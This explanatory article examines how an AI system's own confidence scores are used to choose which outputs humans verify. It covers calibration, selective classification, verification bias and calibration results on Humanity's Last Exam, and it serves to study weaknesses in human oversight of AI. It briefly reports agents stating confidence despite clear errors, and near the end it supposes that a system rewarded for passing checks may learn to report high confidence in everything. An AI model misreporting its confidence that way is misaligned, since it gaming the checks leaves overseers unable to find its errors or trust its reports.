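# Using an AI system's own confidence to decide which of its results humans verify

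## How confidence-based checking works

Confidence-based checking uses an AI system's own confidence to choose which of its results people verify. Confidence here means any numerical estimate of the chance that a result is right, whether the system gives it or someone computes it from the system. People check low-confidence results, while high-confidence results are often used without review. This approach appeals to anyone whose systems produce more code, proofs or experiments than the available experts can read.

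On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them within a day, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on it. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many of the proofs also exist in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every logical step. A proof that passes doesn't need a referee to confirm it is correct. The rest do, and mathematicians with limited time have to choose which ones to check.

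Ordinary research work has the same imbalance. At OpenAI, coding agents, which are programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks by itself, ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23% in March, though the mix of tasks had changed. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Researchers therefore come back to a large mix of sound and faulty work that someone has to sort.

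The easiest way to choose which results humans should check is to use the agents' own confidence. But OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (2026), a field report on eight scientific software projects, reports that agents often expressed confidence even when their work contained clear errors. The project teams did best where they could compare the output with something external, such as an existing tool or simulated data with known answers. Many tasks have no such reference, so people fall back on the agents' confidence to decide what to check.

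### Three rules for choosing what to check

Organizations turn confidence into a decision in three main ways, and each way hides different mistakes.

Under a lowest-first rule, people verify results in order of confidence, starting with the lowest, until they run out of time. A team that can verify 50 results a day checks the 50 with the lowest confidence scores that day. The workload stays constant, and only the order of the scores matters, so doubling or halving every score would select the same 50. The team misses any errors in the other results.

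A threshold rule sets a confidence cutoff instead of a fixed workload. The organization accepts every result with a confidence of, say, 95% or more and sends the rest to people. The number of results they review therefore varies with the confidence scores, and any errors at 95% or above go unreviewed. If a model update raises all the scores, people have fewer results to review, which is easy to mistake for an improvement in the model.

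The third approach is a filter that shows people only the results in which the system has high confidence. Under this approach, a confident error, meaning a wrong result with high confidence, does reach a reader, who may or may not catch it. But nobody sees correct results with low confidence, such as a proof that stays in a log file. The filter can therefore look excellent to its users while it discards a great deal of good work.

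The lowest-first and threshold rules are circular because they use the system's own confidence scores to decide which of its results people check for errors. The harm this causes depends partly on how the system produces those scores.

### Where the number comes from

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities are the most direct source of confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. For a longer answer one can multiply the probabilities along the way, so that three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give about 0.68. The trouble is that a correct answer can take many wordings, which share the probability among them, so the product reflects the choice of words as well as the truth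 of the answer. Systems that sort inputs into fixed categories escape this problem. They commonly use the largest of the probabilities that they assign to the possible labels, one of several methods that Rabanser and Papernot (2025) review in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

A user can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage alongside its answer. This works with any chatbot, including those whose owners do not disclose token probabilities. But the model generates the percentage as text, like the rest of the answer, so it need not match the underlying token probabilities.

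Confidence can also be measured by how often repeated samples agree, without asking the model to state its confidence. The user runs the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If seventeen runs give the same answer, that answer gets a confidence of 85%. This takes twenty times as much computation as a single run. The user also needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for proofs or computer programs. If the model has learned a misconception from its training data, it will tend to repeat it across runs, producing high agreement on a wrong answer.

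In a second pass, the same model assesses an answer it has already produced. A well-known version is P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. The model is given the question and the proposed answer and judges whether the answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to the token "True" is the confidence. For longer work, such as code or a proof, an agent can review its own output and finish with a verdict or a score.

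The last common source of confidence scores is a separate classifier. Researchers run the model on many questions with known answers, record the values in its inner layers, and train the classifier to predict from those values whether each answer was right. They need access to the model's internals and a set of results that somebody has already verified. The classifier learns to recognize the errors in that set, and errors elsewhere may look different.

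Cruder signals sometimes work too. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) used the number of tokens in a model's reasoning, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them. A token count can rank answers usefully without giving the probability that any of them is correct. This difference between ranking answers and estimating probabilities is important to much of confidence-based checking.

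### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, if a system is well calibrated, about 80% of the results it gives 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right results from wrong ones, however high or low the numbers are overall. The table shows the confidence that three imaginary systems assign to ten results each. For each system, the first seven results are right and the last three are wrong.

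| Result | Outcome | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 70% | 98% | 80% |
| 2 | right | 70% | 98% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 70% | 98% | 80% |
| 4 | right | 70% | 98% | 80% |
| 5 | right | 70% | 98% | 60% |
| 6 | right | 70% | 98% | 60% |
| 7 | right | 70% | 98% | 60% |
| 8 | wrong | 70% | 92% | 80% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 92% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 92% | 60% |

The usual measure of calibration is calibration error. One puts results with similar confidence into groups, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

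calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − average confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of results in group k and N is the total number of results. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct result has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

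System A has a calibration error of zero, since it gives 70% throughout and 70% of its results are right. Its AUROC is 0.5, because all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong result are ties. It is perfectly calibrated and useless for ranking. System B is the reverse. Its average confidence is 96.2% against an accuracy of 70%, so with all ten results in one group the calibration error is 26.2 percentage points, yet every right result ranks above every wrong one and the AUROC is 1. (With separate groups for 98% and 92% the calibration error would come to 29 points. The measure depends somewhat on the grouping, and ten results are in any case far too few for a real estimate.)

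System C is closer to what one might see in practice. It gets four of its five results at 80% confidence right and three of its five at 60%, so its calibration error is again zero. Its AUROC is 13/21, or about 0.62.

Now suppose people have time to verify five of the ten results and start with the lowest confidence. System A gives them no guidance, so they pick at random and find 1.5 of the three errors on average. With System B, they find all three errors in the first three checks. With System C, they find two and miss the third, which has 80% confidence. The missed error is consistent with calibration, since one in five results at 80% confidence should be wrong. People can use calibration to estimate how many errors are in that group, but not to identify which results are wrong.

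The systems rank differently with a threshold of 90%. System B, the best at separating right from wrong, now passes all ten results, including the three errors, while the other two systems send everything to people and save no labor. A threshold of 95% would have separated System B's correct results from its errors, but nobody could know that without first verifying a sample. Lowest-first checking needs only discrimination, while a threshold also needs either calibration or a set of verified results for tuning the cutoff.

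Correcting the confidence scores may therefore do little to improve the ranking. Changing System B's 98% scores to 100% and its 92% scores to 0% would make it perfectly calibrated, but a team that starts with the lowest scores would still check the results in the same order. No rescaling can improve System A's ranking, because its scores are all the same. Rabanser and Papernot make the general point that order-preserving corrections to the scores have little effect on how well a system chooses which cases to answer.

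### Chow's rule and selective classification

The threshold rule is older than modern AI. In 1957, C. K. Chow gave machines that recognize printed characters a reject option, which let them pass a character to a person instead of classifying it. In a 1970 paper, he worked out the trade-off between errors and rejections.

Suppose that a wrong result costs $1,000 if it slips through, and that a human check costs $50 and always finds the error. Accepting a result without checking it costs (1 − p) × $1,000 on average, where p is the probability that the result is right, so accepting is cheaper than checking when p is above 95%. Because the total cost is the sum over all results, no rule that uses the same information can have a lower expected cost than taking the cheaper option for each one.

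That proof holds only if p is the true probability. If only 90% of the results with 99% confidence are right, accepting one costs $100 on average, twice the price of the check that the rule skipped. Nothing in the arithmetic reveals this error.

In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener gave the idea a modern theoretical basis under the name selective classification. A selective classifier has two parts, one that produces an answer and one that gives it a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system answers, and otherwise it abstains. Two quantities describe its performance: coverage, the share of cases it answers, and the error rate among those answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it should also lower the error rate if correct answers tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. System A abstains at random, so its error rate averages 30% at any coverage. System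 B reaches zero errors at 70% coverage. System C has an error rate of 30% at full coverage and 20% at half coverage.

A system's overall accuracy limits what any ordering of its results can achieve. A system that is right on 70% of cases could at best answer those 70% with no errors. At 80% coverage it must include some wrong answers, so its accuracy cannot exceed 87.5%. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance from this limit the selective classification gap. At 50% coverage, the gap is zero for System B, 20 points for System C and 30 points for System A. In real systems, they attribute the gap to cases that can't be predicted from the input, models that are too limited for the task, and scores that put cases in the wrong order. Noise from small samples, imperfect training and changes in the data also contribute. Better confidence scores improve the ordering but leave much of the gap that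 comes from other sources.

Zellinger and Thomson give an example that uses current methods. They took 500 of the hardest questions with numeric answers from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and assumed that the questions on which the model's reasoning was longest would go to a human expert. Qwen3 235B got about 3% of all the questions wrong. After it passed 7.5% of them to the expert, its error rate on the rest was about 1%. The expert would get about 38 questions, including about nine of the model's 14 errors. This small amount of human work would therefore deal with most of the errors, but the other five would stand, and the model would already have been right on roughly three of every four questions sent to the expert.

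The result did not carry over to every model. DeepSeek R1 improved from 94% to 97% when it deferred a fifth of the questions, but OpenAI's o3 gained nothing. Zellinger and Thomson speculate that OpenAI had optimized the length of o3's reasoning in ways that weakened the link between length and question difficulty. The signal therefore seems to need testing on each new model.

They also tried a quicker arrangement with two cutoffs. A faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, answered each question first and computed P(True) for its own answer. If its confidence was high, the answer stood. If it was very low, the question went straight to the human, and anything in between went to the slower reasoning model. When Llama settled 60% of the questions this way, with Qwen3 as the reasoning model, response times fell by 38%. But accuracy on the questions the models answered, averaged over deferral rates from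 zero to 20%, fell from 99% to 93%. Llama alone got 31% of the questions wrong, and checking its confidence caught many of those errors but not all.

All these figures assume a human expert who answers instantly and never errs. Zellinger and Thomson point out that the expert's error rate should be judged on difficult questions rather than overall, since the expert receives mostly difficult ones. Someone who answers 99% of typical questions correctly may do much worse on those a model passes along.

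## Why relying on the system's own error estimates is circular

Even an expert who never makes a mistake can correct only the results they check, and under confidence-based checking the system's own estimates determine which results those are. In a hypothetical case, a system produces 1,000 results a week, and a team has time to check 150 of them, always finding the error if there is one. The system reports an error probability (one minus its confidence) of 30% for each of 150 results and 2% for each of the other 850. The 30% is accurate, but the 2% is too low, because 8% of those 850 results are wrong.

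| | Doubtful results | Trusted results | All results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |
| Reported error probability | 30% | 2% | 6.2% |
| Errors to expect from the reports | 45 | 17 | 62 |
| True error rate | 30% | 8% | 11.3% |
| Actual errors | 45 | 68 | 113 |
| Errors the team finds | 45 | 0 | 45 |

The team checks the 150 doubtful results and finds 45 errors, leaving about 68 undetected. Based on the system's reports, it would believe it had caught 45 of 62 errors (73%), when it had actually caught 45 of 113 (40%).

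Nothing in the team's records would reveal this. The system reported a 30% chance of error for the results the team checked, and 30% of them were wrong, so its calibration error on those results is zero, while over all 1,000 results it is 5.1 percentage points. After a year of such weeks, the team would have 7,800 checks on file, but the system would still look perfectly calibrated because all the checks would come from the doubtful group.

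Using the system's own error estimates to decide which results people check is circular, because an estimate that is too low prevents the check that would expose it. If the system reports a 2% error rate where the true rate is 8%, nobody checks those results and the estimate goes uncorrected. By contrast, if it reports 30% where the true rate is 5%, people check those results, find few errors and learn that the estimate was too high.

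### What a check is worth

The same problem appears when a team weighs the cost of checking against the stakes. The natural formula is:

value of a check = reported error probability × loss from an undetected error − cost of the check

The team checks a result when the value of checking it is positive. This is Chow's threshold rule, but with the probability the system reports in place of the true one. In the earlier example of that rule, an undetected error costs $1,000 and a check costs $50. At those prices, checking a doubtful result is worth $250. Checking a trusted result appears to lose $30, but at the true error rate of 8% it would gain $30. By skipping all 850 trusted results, the team saves $42,500 in checks but lets through errors that cost $68,000.

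High stakes protect an important result only if the reported error probability is not too small, because the decision to check depends on that probability multiplied by the loss. Suppose an error would lose $1,000 and a check costs $10. If the system reports a 0.5% probability of error, it estimates an expected loss of $5, so the result goes unchecked. If the true probability is 10%, the expected loss is $100, and the check would have saved a net $90. With a loss of $100,000, the result would be checked at a reported probability of 0.5%, but not at 0.005%. If the system reports a probability of exactly zero, the result goes unchecked however large the loss.

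Error rates of 0.5% and 0.005% both look like near certainty, but a check is worth a hundred times more at the first rate than at the second. A team would have to check about 600 such results without finding an error before it could reasonably rule out the higher rate, and these are the results the team would skip if it followed the formula.

### The selection effect

In the 1,000-result case, the system was overconfident about the trusted results. Estimates that are right on average can also be overconfident about the results people select by sorting on them. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose a company estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are unbiased, the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen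 when the error in its estimate is favorable.

Suppose three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate will then average about 0.85. With 30 options, that average rises to about two, according to a textbook passage quoted in the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

Checking only the results with the highest reported error probabilities tends to leave unchecked the ones whose error the system underestimated. For example, 900 results might all have a true error rate of 10%, while the system reports 2% for 300 of them, 10% for another 300 and 18% for the rest. The average reported probability is 10%, which matches the true rate. A team with time for 300 checks will check the results reported at 18%. The unchecked results reported at 2% contain 30 errors, five times the six implied by their reported probability.

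The checked results are misleading in the opposite direction. The system's error estimates predicted 54 errors among them and the team finds 30, so the system looks too pessimistic. A manager who sees that record may well make things worse by scaling down all the estimates, which would cut the 2% to about 1.1%, or by paying for fewer checks.

Selection matters more when the noise is large compared with the real differences. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows that as the true values of three options move apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54 at a separation of one standard deviation, 0.21 at two and 0.07 at three. The original article gave 0.22, 0.05 and zero because of a mistake in the simulation. By the same logic, sorting results by the system's error estimates does little harm when some results are far more error-prone than others and the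 estimates track this well. It does the most harm among results of similar quality, where the lowest estimates are mostly luck.

Noise can also change the order of the queue. A commenter on the forum post gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but random errors have put their labels anywhere from 36 to 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

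The equivalent for an AI system is a mixture of tasks. Suppose the system estimates its error rate accurately on one kind of task, reporting 5% for results that are wrong 5% of the time. On another kind, results are wrong 10% of the time whatever the system reports, and its reports scatter over 2%, 10% and 18% as before. A team that checks the least confident results first will reach those reported at 5% before those reported at 2%, although the results reported at 2% are twice as likely to be wrong.

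Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as uncertain and use Bayes' rule to combine it with prior knowledge. In practice this pulls extreme estimates toward the average, more strongly when the estimates are noisier. In the 900-result example, the right adjustment would move every report to 10%. The method can work well where there are data to fit it. Mudd and colleagues (2026) report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that their version reduced the bias more than existing methods did in simulations and in evaluations at Meta.

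Adjusting the estimates requires knowing how noisy they are. Another commenter on the forum post objects that the adjusted figures still rest on earlier estimates of value and uncertainty, so the adjustment could hide old mistakes. This objection seems hard to avoid for confidence-based checking, because people can't learn how far the estimates of 2% are from the truth without verifying some of the results with those estimates, and the rule gives them no reason to do so.

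### Learning only where people look

Relying on the system's estimates is also circular in a second way, because the estimates decide which results people check, and those checks are people's only evidence about the estimates. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) assumes in its mathematical model that people find out whether a decision was wrong only if an expert reviews it, and proves that this slows learning. In the worst case, the gap between any checking method and the best possible one shrinks only with the cube root of the number of decisions, while ordinary sampling error shrinks with the square root. Halving the gap therefore takes eight times as many decisions instead of four.

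That result applies to methods that sometimes check trusted decisions. If nobody ever checks them, the team learns nothing about them by waiting longer. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a simple way to calculate the range of accuracies compatible with a set of checks without further assumptions. They count every unchecked result as wrong to get the lowest possible accuracy, and as right to get the highest. In the 1,000-result case, the team has checked 150 results and found 105 correct and 45 wrong. The other 850 could all be wrong or all be right, so the checks are compatible with any overall accuracy from 10.5% to 95.5%. That range includes both the true figure of 88.7% and the 93.8% that the system's reports imply.

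Nobody would believe the lower end, but any evidence against it, such as past performance or benchmark results, has to come from outside the checks. Checking a random sample of the trusted results would supply the missing evidence.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. Hospitals send people with abnormal scans for a biopsy, which settles whether they are ill, but few people with normal scans have one. If researchers judge the scan by the biopsied patients alone, their estimate of its accuracy will be biased. This is called verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction for it in 1983.

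In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate the correction with 500 imaginary patients. Of 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those are ill. Of 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those are ill. The scan is abnormal for 50 of the 55 biopsied patients who are ill, so its sensitivity, the share of ill people it flags, appears to be 91%.

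Begg and Greenes's method applies the illness rate among the biopsied patients to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans makes about 67 ill people, and one eighth of the 400 with normal scans makes 50. The scan therefore flags 67 of 117, a sensitivity of 57%. The share of healthy people with a normal scan moves the other way, from 58% to 91%. As a formula:

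corrected sensitivity = n₁a / (n₁a + n₀b)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people with abnormal and normal scans, and a and b are the shares of biopsied people in each group who are ill.

The bias is just as visible in real data. In *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Arifin and Yusof (2025) work through data on 2,688 patients who had a heart scan. Only 471 of them had the definitive test, including just 44 of the 1,265 whose scan was normal. Correcting for the bias lowers the scan's sensitivity from 97.5% to 82%. The correction doesn't change the illness rate within each group, which is 46% after an abnormal scan and 11% after a normal one. The uncorrected sensitivity is too high because it combines the two groups without accounting for how many patients in each went unverified.

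For an AI system, a doubtful result corresponds to an abnormal scan, and an error to an illness. In the 1,000-result case, all 45 known errors were among the doubtful results, so the system seems to flag 100% of its errors, when it actually flags 40%. The team cannot apply the correction because it requires b, the error rate among checked results in the trusted group, and the team has checked no results in that group.

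Checking a few trusted results would give a value for b, but the correction also assumes that biopsy results are missing at random, in the statistical sense. This means that among people with the same scan result and recorded characteristics, whether someone has a biopsy is unrelated to whether they are ill. The assumption fails if a doctor orders a biopsy for a patient with a normal scan because the patient looks unwell, but doesn't record this reason.

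Something similar can easily happen in an office. If engineers open a trusted result only after a customer complains, they will overestimate the trusted group's error rate. If they open the short, simple ones because they are quick to check, they will probably underestimate it. Arifin and Yusof describe an extension of the method for such cases. The researcher enters a range of guesses for how much more likely ill people are to be verified than healthy people, and gets a range of possible sensitivities.

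Even where the assumption holds, a small number of checks gives unreliable estimates. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding two ill people instead of five among the 40 with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 57% to 77%. Finding one would raise it to 87%, and finding none to 100%. A cervical-cancer study they cite reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no missed cases among the women it verified. A single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

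Cronin and Vickers also simulated screening programs of 5,000 people with a test whose AUROC was 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they verified 10% of the people, mostly those with high test results, 95% of the corrected AUROC estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. They calculated that a study of 5,000 people with such selective verification is about as precise as a fully verified study of 100. An organization that estimates its AI system's AUROC from records of confidence-based checking could get similarly imprecise estimates.

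Researchers often fail to notice verification bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* describes a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of them. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

### Unknown unknowns

Machine-learning researchers found the same problem in active learning, where they often ask people to label the cases a model is least certain about in order to improve it cheaply. In 2011, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost pointed out in *Beat the Machine* that this method misses the errors a model makes confidently. Borrowing from Donald Rumsfeld, they called these errors unknown unknowns, and used known unknowns for the cases where the model is unsure, which people will check anyway.

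Their example was a system that keeps advertisements off web pages with hate speech. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains any. If the model misses 5% of those pages, people have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen pages to find one that it wrongly passed as harmless. Nobody is likely to report the mistake either, whereas a customer will usually notice a fraudulent credit card charge.

Attenberg and colleagues designed a game that paid online workers to submit pages a model would get wrong. The bonus rose with the model's confidence in its mistake, up to 50 cents. For comparison, other people checked a sample of pages spread evenly over the range of confidence. The hate-speech model got 27% of the workers' pages wrong, compared with 9% of the sample. For a second model, which detected adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that the workers found, the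 model had been 100% confident that the page was harmless. A rule based on the model's own error estimates would have left those pages unchecked, however high the stakes, because it would have put their probability of error at zero.

These percentages show that people without special training could find confident errors when they had a reason to look. They do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the workers were hunting for them and could choose from the whole web. The errors also followed patterns, since a new model trained on some of the workers' finds could classify the rest fairly well. But that model did poorly on the errors from the comparison sample, and a model trained on that sample did poorly on the workers' finds. People who study only a model's borderline errors may therefore learn little about its confident ones.

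The problem persists in better models. In a competition that ran until April 2021, Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* invited people to find new examples that models classify confidently and incorrectly.

### Why a useful ranking may be enough

Defenders of confidence-based checking can accept all of this and still recommend it, because checking the least confident results first requires only a useful ranking, as System B showed. In the 1,000-result case, checking the 150 doubtful results found 45 errors, while checking 150 random results would have found about 17. The error rate among the trusted results was four times the estimated 2%, but those results were still safer than the doubtful ones, so defenders can argue that the team used its time well.

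Attenberg and colleagues concede that a team would find the most errors by checking only low-confidence cases. Recent work on correcting datasets also supports the reply. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) deals with two collections of English sentences and their translations into formal logic, some of which are faulty. A language model judges the translations, and people first review the cases where it gives no usable verdict or an uncertain one, leaving the cases it confidently approves until last. Accuracy rises most steeply early in the queue.

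Ranking a model's outputs for review can catch many errors and still miss many others. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a verification layer that accepts some of a medical model's outputs and sends the rest for review. The model got about 1,425 of roughly 5,000 test cases wrong. The layer sent about 1,385 cases for review, of which about 861 were errors, compared with about 395 expected from a random selection of the same size. About 564 errors remained among the accepted outputs, or 16% of them. The researchers could count these errors because they had the correct answer for every case, which a hospital using the system would not have.

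The reply is strongest when a team has a fixed number of checks, all errors do about the same harm, and the only aim is to find as many as possible. It also assumes that the system tends to be less confident where it is wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 labeled documents, describes a case where this assumption failed. Many of the labels were wrong in a consistent way because nobody had defined the boundaries between the categories. A model trained on these labels learned the same mistakes and became confident in them, so its confidence could not help people find the wrong labels, and only human review could establish the error rate.

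A ranking can also be right on average but badly wrong for one kind of task. Suppose 100 of the 850 trusted results come from an unfamiliar kind of task, and half of them are wrong. The other 750 contain 18 errors, so the trusted group has 68 errors in total, an error rate of 8%. A team that checked those 100 results first and used its other 50 checks on doubtful results would find about 65 errors, compared with 45 if it checked only doubtful ones. But a team that checked only doubtful results would have the same record of checks whether or not the trusted group contained this cluster of errors. To spot the problem, it would need information about the tasks that the confidence scores do not reflect.

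Unequal stakes cause a different failure. The team can check the wrong result first even when the system ranks results correctly by their chance of error, because the size of the probabilities matters as well as their order. Suppose a high-confidence result would cost $10,000 if wrong and a low-confidence one would cost $1,000. If the system reports error rates of 2% and 30%, the expected losses are $200 and $300, so the team checks the low-confidence result first. But if the true rates are 8% and 30%, the expected losses are $800 and $300, and the team should have checked the high-confidence result first.

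The number of errors among the unchecked results matters when deciding how many checks to pay for, or whether those results are good enough to use. Going by the system's reports, a manager would expect 17 errors among the 850 trusted results and might release them. If the manager expected 68, they might hire another reviewer instead. The number of errors the team finds per hour doesn't help with this decision, because a team can be very efficient at finding errors in the results it checks while knowing nothing about the rest.

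The ranking may also stop being useful, because a system that developers reward for passing checks may learn to report high confidence in whatever it produces.

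## Exam questions: how well stated confidence matches accuracy

An exam with an answer key is the simplest way to compare a model's confidence with its accuracy. The grader marks every answer, including those with the highest confidence, so verification bias cannot arise. The best-known recent example is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI finalized in April 2025. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, about 41% of which are in mathematics. Others ask how many tendons a certain bone supports in hummingbirds, or which syllables in a Hebrew psalm end in a consonant.

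A model writes a short answer to each question and states its confidence as a percentage. Another model then compares the answer with the key. The exam's calibration error differs slightly from the version defined earlier, because it squares the gap in each group before averaging and takes the square root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (nₖ / N) × (accuracyₖ − average confidenceₖ)² )

Root mean square (RMS) calibration error gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy than ordinary calibration error does. If confidence exceeds accuracy by 10 points for half of the answers and by 50 points for the other half, the ordinary error is 30 points and the RMS error is about 36.

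### Accuracy has risen faster than calibration

Early results were very poor. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 89 points. By August 2025, GPT-5 led Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard with 25.3% right and an error of 50 points. The top model on the current leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, gets 54.8% right with an error of 39 points.

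In a little over a year, the best accuracy more than doubled, while the most accurate model's calibration error fell by about a fifth. That fall is weak evidence of better-calibrated confidence, because the error shrinks automatically as accuracy rises. A model with 100% confidence in every answer would have a calibration error of 100 minus its accuracy, which the last column of the table shows for comparison.

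| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if confidence were always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| Third place now | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Second place now | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| First place now | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |

If the current leader had claimed complete certainty in every answer, its calibration error would have been 45, still lower than GPT-5's 50. Its actual error is only six points below that 45. GPT-4o's error was eight points below what constant certainty would have given it. By this comparison, the leader's confidence is hardly more informative than GPT-4o's was, and nearly all of the improvement in its calibration error comes from getting more questions right.

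Progress has been uneven. The second- and third-place models have almost the same accuracy, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51, respectively. Scale lists calibration errors for six models with accuracy above 40%, and three of those errors are 50 or more, no better than GPT-5's. High accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee good calibration, though the second-place model has both, at least by this measure.

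### A lower error can come from lower numbers

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a calibration error of 34, less than half the 83 of its predecessor, o1. To test whether o3 had become better at judging its own answers, *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept each model's answers but replaced its confidence with random numbers from 0 to 100. With random confidence, o3's error was about the same, at 36, while o1's fell to 45.

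o1 had given high confidence to most answers, 93% on average. o3 spread its confidence almost evenly over the whole range and averaged 55%. On an exam where models get most questions wrong, stating lower numbers reduces the calibration error whether or not those numbers go to the right answers. When Han and colleagues plotted o3's accuracy at each level of confidence, they saw no strong relationship. People who checked o3's answers in order of confidence would probably have found few more errors than people who checked at random.

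On easy questions, stated confidence can match accuracy closely. Han and colleagues also tested the models on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems that they nearly always solve. o1 reported 100% confidence on almost all of them and got 96.4% right, so its calibration error was only 4 points. From GSM8K to the harder exam, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points, but its average confidence fell by only 7. A team that had tested o1 only on easy problems would have thought its confidence reliable, and with a threshold of 90%, most of its answers to the hard questions would then have skipped human review.

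Stated confidence also depends on how people ask for it. On GSM8K, o3 was too cautious, with an average confidence of 84% against 96.7% accuracy, and its calibration error was 24. Han and colleagues then added an instruction to explain the confidence score. o3 still gave no explanation, but it stopped giving scores in the lower half of the range, and its calibration error fell to 9 while its accuracy hardly changed. An organization that sets a confidence threshold would therefore need to retest it after any change to the prompt, even one that seems harmless.

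### How the choice of questions inflates overconfidence

Humanity's Last Exam makes models look more overconfident than they would on ordinary questions, because its organizers kept questions that models had failed. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that several leading models would get wrong. About 13,000 attempts succeeded, and human reviewers chose the final set from those questions.

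Choosing exam questions because a model got them wrong can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence each and gets 200 wrong. On an exam made up of only those 200 questions, its accuracy would be zero and its calibration error would be 80 percentage points. This is the same selection effect as before, but here people select on the errors themselves instead of on noisy estimates of them.

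The organizers acknowledge that low scores are partly by design. Filtering the questions should most affect the models used as the filter and have a weaker effect on later models, though these probably share some of the same misconceptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out after the exam and still had a calibration error of 72. The exam is therefore good evidence that models make many confident errors on questions of this kind, but it cannot show how common such errors are in everyday use. The same limit applies to the hate-speech pages that Attenberg and colleagues paid people to find.

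Mistakes in the answer key also inflate apparent overconfidence. If a model gives a correct answer with high confidence but the key is wrong, the grader counts a confident error. The organizers paid people to report mistakes until March 2025 and have continued to correct the questions in a separate version called HLE-Rolling, last released in September 2026. Scale Labs describes HLE-Rolling as a replacement to use once leading models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point where flaws in the questions hide further progress. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis already lists the original among its legacy evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking* and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its main index.

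Wrong reference answers could explain only part of the current errors. If the answer key were wrong for 10% of the questions, measured accuracy would fall by at most 10 points, so the gap between average confidence and accuracy would grow by at most 10. That would matter a good deal for the model with an error of 20, but it would leave most of the error unexplained for models around 50.

### Other exams show smaller but similar gaps

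In October 2026, Choi and colleagues published calibration results for newer models on two other exams. MMLU-Pro consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and MMMU-Pro adds images such as diagrams. The questions weren't chosen based on whether the models in the study failed them, so the filter in Humanity's Last Exam can't account for the results.

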